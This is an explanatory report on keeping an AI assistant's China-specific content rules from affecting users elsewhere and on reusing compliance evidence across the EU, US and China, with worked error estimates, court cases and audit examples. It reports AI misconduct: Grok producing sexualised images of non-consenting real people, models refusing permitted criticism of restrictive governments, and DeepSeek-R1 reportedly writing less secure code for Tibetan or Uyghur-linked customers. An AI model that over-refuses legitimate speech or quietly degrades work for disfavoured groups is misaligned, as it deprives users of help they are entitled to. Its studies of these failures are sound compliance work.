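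The notice in step 4 also helps the company find mistakes. A user in Paris who reads that Chinese law prevents an answer knows that something has gone wrong and can report it.

### How often the wrong policy would apply

Let *d* be the share of requests on which the policies differ, *m* the share assigned to the wrong place, and *f* the share of correctly assigned requests on which the policy fails. The share of all requests that get the wrong treatment is then roughly

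*d* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

With invented values of 0.5% for *d*, 2% for *m* and 1% for *f*, this gives 0.005 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.000149, or 149 requests per million. An assistant that answers 10 million requests a day would treat about 1,490 of them wrongly. About two thirds of those mistakes come from location errors, so halving *m* would cut the rate to about 100 per million, while halving *f* would cut it only to about 125.

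The estimate makes four assumptions:

- Requests on which the policies differ are no more likely than others to get the wrong location.
- Every such request with the wrong location gets the wrong treatment. This slightly overstates the problem, because the policies for two places may agree on a particular question.
- The company measured *f* on requests where the policies differ, and not on ordinary ones.
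- The policy has no effect on the 99.5% of requests where it should make no difference.

The first assumption is doubtful, because people asking sensitive questions have more reason to hide their location. If 10% of these requests had the wrong location, the rate would be 0.005 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01), or 545 per million. The last assumption matters more, because a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of ordinary questions would add 995 mistakes per million, several times as many as all the others together.

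An average over all requests also hides the risk to the people the policy affects. Someone who asks a question on which the policies differ has a 2.98% chance of getting the wrong treatment. The mistakes also differ in seriousness. A Parisian who is wrongly refused misses an answer, whereas a frank answer in the wrong country may endanger the person who receives it. The case should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of mistake.

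The company can test the third step directly. If it randomly samples 300 requests on which the policies differ, and the assistant follows the policy on all of them, the company can be about 95% confident that *f* is below 1%. Checking *m* is harder, because the company needs a sample of users whose true location it knows.

### What X restricted, and where

In January 2026, Grok's operators tried to use geofencing to end a scandal in which users of the social network X were getting the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this limit applied to all users. It blocked the *creation* of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing only in jurisdictions where that is illegal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative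 AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026). X also restricted image tools to paying subscribers so that it could hold people who misused them to account.

When the Associated Press checked the next morning, free users could still reach the editing tool through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis. Those images don't show that the geofence failed, since making them may be legal in California. But free users' access to the editing tool shows that the subscribers-only rule did not yet cover every route to the same system. A claim about a policy therefore has to list the routes it covers.

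Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain ran a longer test in mid and late January, using photographs of themselves and one another. They reported that Grok still produced sexualised images in most attempts, even when they told it the person had not consented.

The set of places covered by "where it is illegal" was also changing. British law already prohibited sharing such images, but the offence of creating them was not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons notes that the investigation by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, therefore did not cover their creation. The government then announced that it would bring the new offence into force immediately. A company that blocks something only where it is illegal has to update its list of places on the day a law takes effect.

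Regulators continued to act after the announcement. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on 12 January and continued it after welcoming X's measures three days later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. California and French prosecutors opened investigations, India sent X a formal notice, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, and the EU later banned systems that lack adequate safeguards against such images.

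This evidence does not show that regulators reject geofencing itself. Ofcom stated that the UK's Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see, and that platforms can protect people in the UK without doing so. It also reports that, as a result of its enforcement, some high-risk sites are no longer available from UK IP addresses.

### What a court has accepted as territorial compliance

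In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered how far a territorial restriction has to reach. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from search results for their name. Google removed such links only from the versions of its site for EU countries. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted them removed from every version and fined Google €100,000 for refusing. Google had offered to hide the links from anyone searching from the person's own country, whichever version they used, but the CNIL thought this was not enough.

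The Court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU member states. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that prevented, or at least "seriously discouraged", people in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the name.

Users can misstate their location, so no system could meet a rule that required perfect separation. The Court's judgment, as worded, requires less. An error rate like the one estimated above might well be low enough, but the judgment concerns search results and data protection, and a court could set a different standard for a chatbot.

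Under *Google v CNIL*, territorial compliance may not always be enough. The Court said that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal, so a national authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, the Court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering a platform to remove a defamatory post worldwide. The company's EU module should therefore cite *Google v CNIL* only for the rule it interprets, not for geofencing in general.

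### A test of ten models from Australia

The judgment also concerned only whether people inside the EU could still see content that the law required to be hidden. An AI assistant may more often make the opposite mistake, applying one country's restrictions to people elsewhere. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) reported that Claude had agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China.

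The story is based on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its funding from a trust that Meta paid for. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have since released newer models. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

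For each place, the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government in general. They sent seven requests about each target and repeated every request five times. Two requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. This made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced an answer. The researchers sent all the requests in English from an Australian network address to models hosted mostly in the United States, with the cloud providers' extra filters off.

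The models refused 14% of requests to criticise the permissive places and 34% of requests to criticise the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is wide (2.8 to 27) because there were only ten places. Refusal rates hardly differed between the two groups for opinions (41% in both) or violence (94% and 92%).

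The averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows the eight for which the Board gives both rates in its text.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
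| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 tended to refuse regardless of the place. Llama 4 Maverick refused only when the target was in a restrictive place. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have had both problems. Two models never refused, so a developer can avoid the gap.

A faulty location check is an unlikely explanation, because nobody in the test was in Thailand or China and no Australian law forbids such criticism. Some models did mention foreign law, including Gemini 3 Pro, which cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. But the Board warns that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused, and the Board could not determine the cause.

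Some of the results have better explanations than a law affecting answers outside its jurisdiction. The request for a flyer began "There is a protest in" and named the place, so when the place was Bangkok, a model could have assumed that the user was there and at risk of prison. Models refused flyers more often than limericks. When they advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. The Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China, but its flyer request did not describe that person. Naming Brisbane as the place of the protest would have tested this concern directly.

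Local law also doesn't easily explain the refusal rate for Taiwan. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise the Taiwanese authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Chinese rules don't easily explain this either, since Beijing would be unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's president. It seems more likely that the model tends to avoid any subject that looks contentious.

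Restrictions can also enter a model through its training data. The Associated Press reports that a May 2026 study in *Nature* found US-built models vulnerable to foreign government influence when they train on text in other languages. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that it is not generally considered one, but said in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A geofence would not prevent this difference, because someone asking in Chinese from Paris gets the Chinese-language answer even when the software correctly places her in France.

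### Chinese models used outside China

Chinese models provide a more direct test, because their developers must satisfy Chinese content rules and people use the models worldwide. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models from 28 developers with 32 politically sensitive questions about China and 32 matched questions, and found the China-specific refusals concentrated in models of Chinese origin. A first run with only eight questions had wrongly suggested that these refusals were widespread among other developers' models too.

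In another test, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those involving these claims.

A restriction on a system's answers may be in the model or in the service around it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, sent 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight systems, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Answers from the version on DeepSeek's own site differed significantly from those of the other systems, but answers from the version on Amazon's cloud did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American topics, neither version stood out. A company that tested only the Amazon version would have missed the restriction, while testing only DeepSeek's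 site might have led it to attribute the effect of a filter to the model.

But some of the restriction seems to be in the model. The Oversight Board used DeepSeek-R1 through Google's cloud, without extra filters, and still found the gap between 4% and 30%. The security company CrowdStrike ran the model's published weights itself and found that it refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model had often planned the code before it refused.

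CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing sensitive. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the programming task was the same.

The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human expert on 91% of 85 samples. Each description received only 250 answers, so the Tibet result could be partly luck, especially since the researchers had 121 descriptions to choose examples from. Their finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure is better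 evidence than any single figure.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write bad code. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and that this affected unrelated work. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for a professed Islamic State group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. That result need not come from Chinese censorship, because a model from any country might do worse work for a terrorist group.

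An independent attempt to reproduce the effect failed. In the post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz compared two of the sensitive descriptions with a neutral one, on 20 tasks run five times each and on 282 samples from a public security test. Neither comparison showed a noticeable difference.

This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per description, the test would miss a real rise from 19% to 27% more often than not. In the first comparison, the model's code was also insecure about 85% of the time even without a sensitive description, which left little room for it to get worse. The author notes that CrowdStrike omitted many details of its method and that his own team had no background in security. The effect on code remains plausible but unconfirmed.

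If training for China had taught the model to associate Uyghurs with trouble, the assistant might rank an applicant in Berlin lower because their CV mentioned volunteering for a Uyghur charity. A filter for political questions would not detect this. The company can easily check for it by having the assistant rank pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name of the charity.

### Telling a leak from a habit

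The company needs to know whether an unwanted refusal comes from a local rule applied in the wrong market or from a general tendency of the system, because the remedies differ. It has to separate the markets better to fix the first, but it has to correct a general tendency everywhere, and moving the Chinese assistant to another server would not remove it.

A high refusal rate on political requests could reflect a political cause or a general tendency to refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a difference-in-differences design to separate the two, comparing four Chinese and four American models on 58 political requests and 58 equally severe requests on other subjects. If the Chinese models simply refuse more of everything, the gap between the two groups should be about the same for both kinds of request. A wider gap for political requests points to a political cause. With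 only eight models, there are 70 ways to label four as Chinese and four as American, so even the most extreme result possible would have a 1 in 70 chance of arising at random.

The company can use the same subtraction on its own model before and after fine-tuning it for China. The table shows invented refusal rates for users in Paris.

| Questions from Paris | Before | After, if a rule leaks | After, if the model refuses more of everything |
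|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Equally sensitive subjects elsewhere | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Extra rise for Chinese politics | – | 7 points | 0 points |

The refusal rate on Chinese politics reaches 12% in both cases, so testing only questions about China would not distinguish them. Either result would still disprove the non-interference claim, because a change made for China altered the responses people in Paris receive.

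*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures in several languages, warns that a model sometimes refuses because it doesn't recognise the person, so a refusal need not mean intentional censorship. Because of this third cause, people have to read a sample of the refusals before the company draws conclusions from the count.

The tests should also cover more than one language. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that six of the eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese, so all eight would have passed a non-interference test run only in English.

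### Evidence for non-interference

How much testing the company needs depends on how it applies the Chinese policy. If the policy consists only of instructions and filters that the software loads for China, the company can show that the weights, instructions and filters for every other market are the same files as before. It then only has to test that the software never loads the Chinese instructions and filters elsewhere.

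If the company retrains weights that all markets share, inspecting files will not help. It has to put the same questions to the assistant in every other market before and after the change. With 3,000 questions and a refusal rate of about 4%, chance alone would move the rate by around half a percentage point, so the company could detect a rise of 1.5 points but not a quarter of a point. The questions should cover medicine and applicant rankings as well as politics, since CrowdStrike's result, if it is real, appeared in work with no political content.

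Separate weights for China make interference much less likely, but don't rule it out. Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on a mixture of answers from DeepSeek's own service and from Claude. The more of DeepSeek's answers the mixture contained, the more evasive the new model became on Chinese topics, and the change was detectable after a single pass through the data. Developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones. If the company did this with answers from its Chinese assistant, the next version of the Paris assistant would pick up the restriction, even though the two assistants had always run on separate servers.

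## Which evidence can be reused across jurisdictions

Testing the assistant in every market before and after each change is expensive, so the company will want to reuse each result. Suppose it has finished its EU case and is starting on the US one. Some of the test reports, audits, studies and legal opinions in its EU file would support a claim in the US case just as well, and others would support nothing there. For the rest, the company could keep the method but would need new data.

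### Four questions about each record

Before citing a record in a second case, the company should ask four questions:

- **Version:** does the second market use the same weights, instructions and filters as the system that the company tested?
- **Property:** is the second claim about the same property?
- **Population:** do the people, languages and requests in the test represent those in the second market?
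- **Criterion:** does the second rule set put the pass mark in the same place?

Evidence can be reused unchanged if the answers to all four questions are yes, ignoring any that don't apply. If the property is the same but another answer is no, only the method can be reused. If no other rule set calls for a claim about that property, the evidence is valid for only one rule set.

| Evidence about the assistant | Which answer is no elsewhere | Class |
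|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the model's weights | None | Transfers unchanged |
| List of training-data sources | None | Transfers unchanged |
| Watermark detection rate on English answers | Population, where users write in other languages | Method transfers |
| Accuracy on medical questions | Population and criterion, because languages and treatment guidelines differ | Method transfers |
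| Study of whether ranking criteria predict job performance | Population | Method transfers |
| Impact ratios from a New York hiring audit | Population and criterion | Method transfers |
| Pass in the Chinese content test | Property, because the 31 risks come from a Chinese standard | One rule set only |
| Record of why using ethnicity data was strictly necessary | Property, because this is a condition of EU law | One rule set only |

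These classes apply only if the markets share one model. If the company retrains the assistant for China, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the answer to the version question becomes "no" for almost everything else in the file.

When only the method can be reused, the amount of new work depends heavily on what differs. If only the criterion differs, the company can apply the new pass mark to the old data in an afternoon. A different population requires new data, which for job performance could mean following new hires for a year. For a new version of the system, the company has to run the tests again, though often with the same questions.

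The company should therefore keep its raw measurements as well as its verdicts. A pass in the Chinese content test is of little use to a US agency, but the model's answers to the test questions aren't tied to any rule set. A historian could grade the same answers for accuracy, and an engineer could use them as a baseline when testing for non-interference. *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification system for cloud services designed on this principle. One metric records which version of an encryption protocol a service uses, and the system relates the result to the requirements of the auditor's chosen certification scheme. Banse and colleagues had built only preliminary versions of the components, so they had no figures for how much evidence companies would reuse.

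A company that builds on somebody else's model may struggle to confirm even that the version it tested is the one now in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that the developer may update the model outside the company's control, so the company can't assume that the configuration it tested will stay the same. Research offers little guidance on how long a result remains valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps, and found only 14 on validity over time.

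### How a read-across argument works

When a record doesn't transfer unchanged, the company can still try a read-across argument, which uses evidence accepted under one rule set to support a claim under another. In Kelly's example, a developer has evidence that its aircraft software complies with one of the assurance levels in DO-178B, the civil aviation guidance. A military customer wants the software to meet an integrity level in the British Defence Standard 00-55. The two documents have different requirements, so the developer can't use the civil claim directly in the military case.

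Kelly puts a separate module between them, and its argument works from both ends:

1. The author takes the military claim and breaks it into what 00-55 requires, such as particular kinds of testing, coding standards and a suitable programming language.
2. The author takes the civil claim and breaks it into the requirements that DO-178B sets for that level. Because the software complies, the author infers that it satisfies each of them.
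3. The author looks for civil requirements that support each military one.

The developer has to produce new evidence for any military requirement that the existing evidence doesn't support. For example, 00-55 called for mathematical proof for the most critical software, whereas DO-178B allowed such methods only as an alternative to its usual ones. A developer with an ordinary civil approval would probably have had no proofs.

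Kelly warns that his diagram is simplified, because it shows civil claims directly supporting military ones, whereas real links would need longer chains of argument. The second step is also weak if the civil assessor granted an exception, because the software then counts as compliant without satisfying every requirement. Whoever writes the argument therefore needs the assessor's full report as well as the certificate. Kelly expects developers to reuse a well-defined read-across argument in later cases.

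### A New York hiring audit in an EU case

Suppose an independent auditor has tested the assistant's rankings for an employer in New York City and found every impact ratio above 0.80. The company wants to use the audit to support an EU claim that the ranking causes no unjustified indirect discrimination. The table breaks the claim into parts and matches the audit to each.

| Part of the EU claim | What the audit offers | Gap |
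|---|---|---|
| The company tested the version that the EU uses | The auditor's record of the version | None if the versions match |
| The ranking does not disadvantage women or men | Impact ratios by sex | The applicants were American |
| The ranking does not disadvantage an ethnic group | Impact ratios by race or ethnicity | The applicants and the categories were American |
| The same for age, religion, disability and sexual orientation | Nothing | New tests, where the law allows the company to use the data |
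| Any remaining disadvantage is justified | Nothing | Evidence that the criteria are appropriate and necessary |

The audit's ethnic categories make it harder to reuse in Europe. New York's rules take them from the federal report on employees' race and sex, which counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white. If the assistant marked down applicants with Moroccan names, the audit would mix their results with those of everyone else counted as white. An assessor in Brussels or Paris would ask about applicants of Moroccan descent among the first groups. American data also usually have no category for Roma.

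So the audit supports the much narrower claim that an independent auditor has checked how the company calculates selection rates. This still saves some work, because the company can use the same software and procedure on European applicants once it has chosen suitable categories and collected the data lawfully.

Evidence can be easier to reuse in one direction than in the other. To satisfy EU law, the company has to look for criteria that would work as well while doing less harm to any group. If it finds none, the search would also help an American employer at the third step of a Title VII case, where the applicant has to identify such an alternative. The New York audit would not help as much in the EU, because its ratios only measure a disadvantage.

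Companies can also apply a standard from one jurisdiction in another without arguing that it fits. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample check for the EU AI Act's rules on data. The data behind a credit-scoring system passes if the impact ratio by sex is at least 0.80, and the stated justification is "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)". Citing the source is good practice because it lets reviewers challenge the number. But the rule is American guidance on hiring, so someone still has to argue that 0.80 is suitable for European loans.

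Anyone who reuses an impact ratio also has to check which outcome it counts, because ratios for different outcomes can have the same name. In a test on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report an impact ratio by sex of 0.818, which passes. They also give rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Those rates match the shares of bad credit risks in the dataset. For good risks, the rates are 72.32% for men and 64.84% for women, and the ratio is about 0.90.

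### Common dossiers and audits in other industries

The best-known example of shared evidence comes from medicine. Companies seeking approval for a drug in Europe, the United States or Japan use the Common Technical Document, which regulators and the drug industry agreed on in 2000 through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It has five modules. Module 1 varies by region and contains application forms and the proposed product information. The other four are the same across regions and cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. China's regulator joined the ICH in 2017, so all three of the assistant's markets take part.

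Regulators can reach different decisions on a common dossier. Under guidance that the ICH adopted in 1998, a regulator considers whether genes, diet or medical practice could make a drug work differently in its region. If so, it can request a bridging study, an additional study there to test whether the foreign results apply. The company could use the same approach for the assistant. Before offering rankings in Brazil, it could run a small study of Brazilian applicants to check whether the criteria predict performance about as well as they did in Europe, and run a full study only if they don't.

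In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, on the basis of a trial conducted entirely in China. The dossier's format was not an obstacle, but the FDA's advisers doubted that the results applied to American patients and had voted 14 to 1 to require more evidence before approval. The FDA also wanted a trial that compared the drug with current treatment and measured how long patients lived, which the Chinese trial was not designed to do.

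Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system covers the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, including those specific to each country. Each regulator still makes its own decisions. Canada requires the audit for most devices, while the FDA accepts it in place of routine inspections but still reviews the devices themselves. The EU is only an observer and China is not a member, so even this successful programme would not allow any two of the assistant's three markets to share an audit.

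Engineers have faced a similar problem when safety standards differ between industries. The European project OPENCOSS defined a Common Certification Language, a shared vocabulary meant to help companies reuse evidence from one industry in another. The proposal for its successor, AMASS (2015), set a target of cutting the cost of recertifying a product by 40% through reuse.

*Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by de la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle, describes 11 industrial case studies in which AMASS then tried its tools. Engineers used the tool for matching equivalent parts of different standards in two studies, including Honeywell's attempt to reuse automotive evidence in aircraft. They used an assistant for reusing assurance material in three. When asked about the main benefits, practitioners mentioned support for reusing evidence in only one study and system modelling in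 six.

Each team chose the tools that suited its project, and many projects had no second standard to satisfy, so these low numbers don't mean that reuse failed. But de la Vara and colleagues acknowledge that cost savings are hard to show directly because precise data are lacking, so the 40% remains a target.

Regulators everywhere want to know whether a drug is pure, safe and effective, so the common modules for medicines and medical devices cover questions that all of them share. AI lacks this advantage because regulators' questions can differ by country. American and Chinese officials, for example, want to know different things about an AI system's answer on Chinese history.

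### Crosswalks and joint tests for AI

Many tables, called crosswalks, match the requirements of one AI framework to those of another. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that link this framework to others, some made by NIST and some by outside organizations such as Microsoft. In October 2023, IMDA (2023), the Singaporean agency behind the AI Verify testing framework, announced that its framework and NIST's were "aligned". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk between the two as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. A second crosswalk, from NIST (2025), covers generative AI.

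One row of the NIST (2023) table matches the American requirement that an organisation have effective, transparent policies for AI risks to 17 items under nine AI Verify headings, from reproducibility to human oversight. This helps a company find relevant records, but it is far from a read-across argument. It doesn't establish that evidence for all 17 items would be enough, or that a company with evidence for only 12 would fall short, so somebody still has to do the third of Kelly's steps.

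Crosswalks between voluntary frameworks also omit most legal requirements. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts the American NIST framework to Canadian rules, notes that the framework offers limited guidance on specific legal requirements or on complying in several jurisdictions at once.

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, designs one evidence base for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Dhiman warns that treating an ISO certificate as proof of legal compliance would be "a category error with liability consequences", because the certificate shows that an organisation runs its management system properly, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. Compliance with a European harmonised standard does create a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has adopted the standard for that purpose.

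Dhiman also keeps each framework's risk rating separate. A recruitment system is high-risk in the EU because EU law lists recruitment as a high-risk use, even if measurements under the NIST framework find little remaining risk. Averaging the two ratings would produce a number that has no meaning under either framework. His proposal seems sensible, but it is conceptual work by one author, and nobody has yet measured how much duplicated effort it would save.

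Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose storing evidence in OSCAL, a NIST format for cybersecurity records, which they extended with 16 fields for AI. One file can then link the same measurement to the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO standard. They tested the format on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging model, but not on a language model. The first author founded the company that maintains the software. Regulators would have to agree to accept such files.

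Portable files can encourage people to mistake having a record for having enough evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) contains 64 synthetic cases about decisions by AI agents, some with damaged or incomplete records. Simple checks that looked only for a trace of the agent's activity overstated the evidence in 75% of the cases. A method that checked the records for answers to particular questions, such as who authorised an action, never overstated the evidence, although its average accuracy was only about 56%. Solozobov devised both the cases and that method, so the exact figures matter less than the kind of error they illustrate.

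Government institutes have run tests together as well as comparing documents. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint project to learn whether test results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

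*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (June 2025) covers tests of two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The tests used more than 6,000 new translations of prompts, and both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the reliability of the automatic grader.

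If the company reuses its method by translating its medical questions into Greek and keeping the same grading software, a lower score could mean that the assistant is less accurate in Greek or that the grading software is. Greek speakers have to grade a sample by hand before the company can tell the two apart.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later joint exercise that applied the same approach to AI agents. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a participant in either project, so for now these tests are more useful as a source of methods than as evidence all three markets would accept.

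### Reasons to keep evidence apart

Some evidence would be useful in another jurisdiction but can't legally be sent there. The EU's special permission to use ethnicity data for bias tests applies only if the data isn't passed to anyone else, so an American auditor can't receive it. All three markets also restrict exports of personal data. The EU requires legal safeguards for data that leave it. China requires a security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate for many transfers, and forbids giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval. Since April 2025, a US rule has restricted transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China.

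A single archive of job applications from all three markets could breach several laws at once. The company can avoid most of this risk by keeping the applications in their own markets, running the same test program in each, and exporting only totals for large groups.

Tests can also become less useful when too many people see them. If the company gives its medical questions to three regulators and one publishes them, the questions may end up in the training data for the next model. That model could then score well by repeating memorized answers. The company should show some questions only to an assessor.

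Another danger is that one government may use a file the company wrote for another. Suppose the EU file records that an early ranking disadvantaged one ethnic group, and that engineers compared how four possible repairs affected each group. An EU official might take this as evidence of care, but a rejected applicant in Texas could use the same pages to argue disparate impact, and the US Justice Department might treat the comparison as evidence that the company chose a ranking because of race. In most US courts, a company that voluntarily shows a legally privileged analysis to one government agency can no longer withhold it from other opponents.

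The Chinese file is sensitive because it lists answers that failed the content test, some of which may be accurate criticism of the government. If the company built its test questions from real conversations, the file might also help officials find the people who asked them.

A company that keeps its files apart still can't make claims it knows to be false. If a test in Europe shows that the shared model marks down women who took career breaks, the company can't honestly tell a US customer that the ranking is free of this problem, even if the test never leaves Europe. An independent assessor could review all the files and confirm to each regulator that nothing in the other files contradicts the case it received. The regulators would have to trust the assessor, and local law would have to permit the access.

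### What happens when a shared test is wrong

Sharing evidence also means that one flaw can undermine every case that relies on it. Suppose there is a 0.05 probability that a test of medical accuracy is invalid, perhaps because the grading software gives higher scores to confident wording. If each of the three markets has its own test and the flaws are independent, the probability that all three cases lose their support is 0.05³ = 0.000125. If they share one test, the probability is 0.05, which is 400 times as high.

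| | Three independent tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that all three cases lose support | 0.000125 | 0.05 |
| Probability that at least one case loses support | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143 | 0.05 |
| Average number of cases that lose support | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Sharing evidence across markets doesn't change the average number of failures. It makes any failure less likely, but a failure that does occur affects every market at once. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on the claim. If the evidence for the watermark fails in three markets on the same day, the company is briefly embarrassed, but if the evidence for medical accuracy fails, it may have to withdraw medical answers from all its users at once, after giving them advice that nobody had properly checked.

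Truly independent tests are also hard to obtain. If one team writes all three, or all three use the same grading software, they can share a flaw. Reliability engineers often estimate this by assuming that a fixed fraction of failures has a common cause. If that fraction is 10% here, the probability that all three tests are invalid is roughly

0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)³ ≈ 0.0051

This is about 40 times the figure for independent tests, even though nine flaws in ten are still independent. Three tests from one laboratory therefore give much less protection than three independent tests would.

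Sharing a test also saves money, which the company can spend on improving it. If paying for more questions and human graders reduced the probability of an invalid test from 0.05 to 0.01, the average number of cases losing support would fall from 0.15 to 0.03. All three cases would still lose support together with probability 0.01, which is 80 times the probability with three independent tests that each have a 0.05 chance of being invalid.

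For claims about serious harm, the company can combine one good shared test with a small independent check in each market. For medicine, local doctors could write and grade 50 questions of their own. Suppose the shared test has a 5% chance of being invalid, and the check in each of the three markets independently has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw. Then the probability that the test is invalid and no market notices is 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.00625, or 1 in 160. The contracts between modules list every case that relies on the test, so doctors in Chicago who find a flaw can alert the teams in Europe and China the same day.
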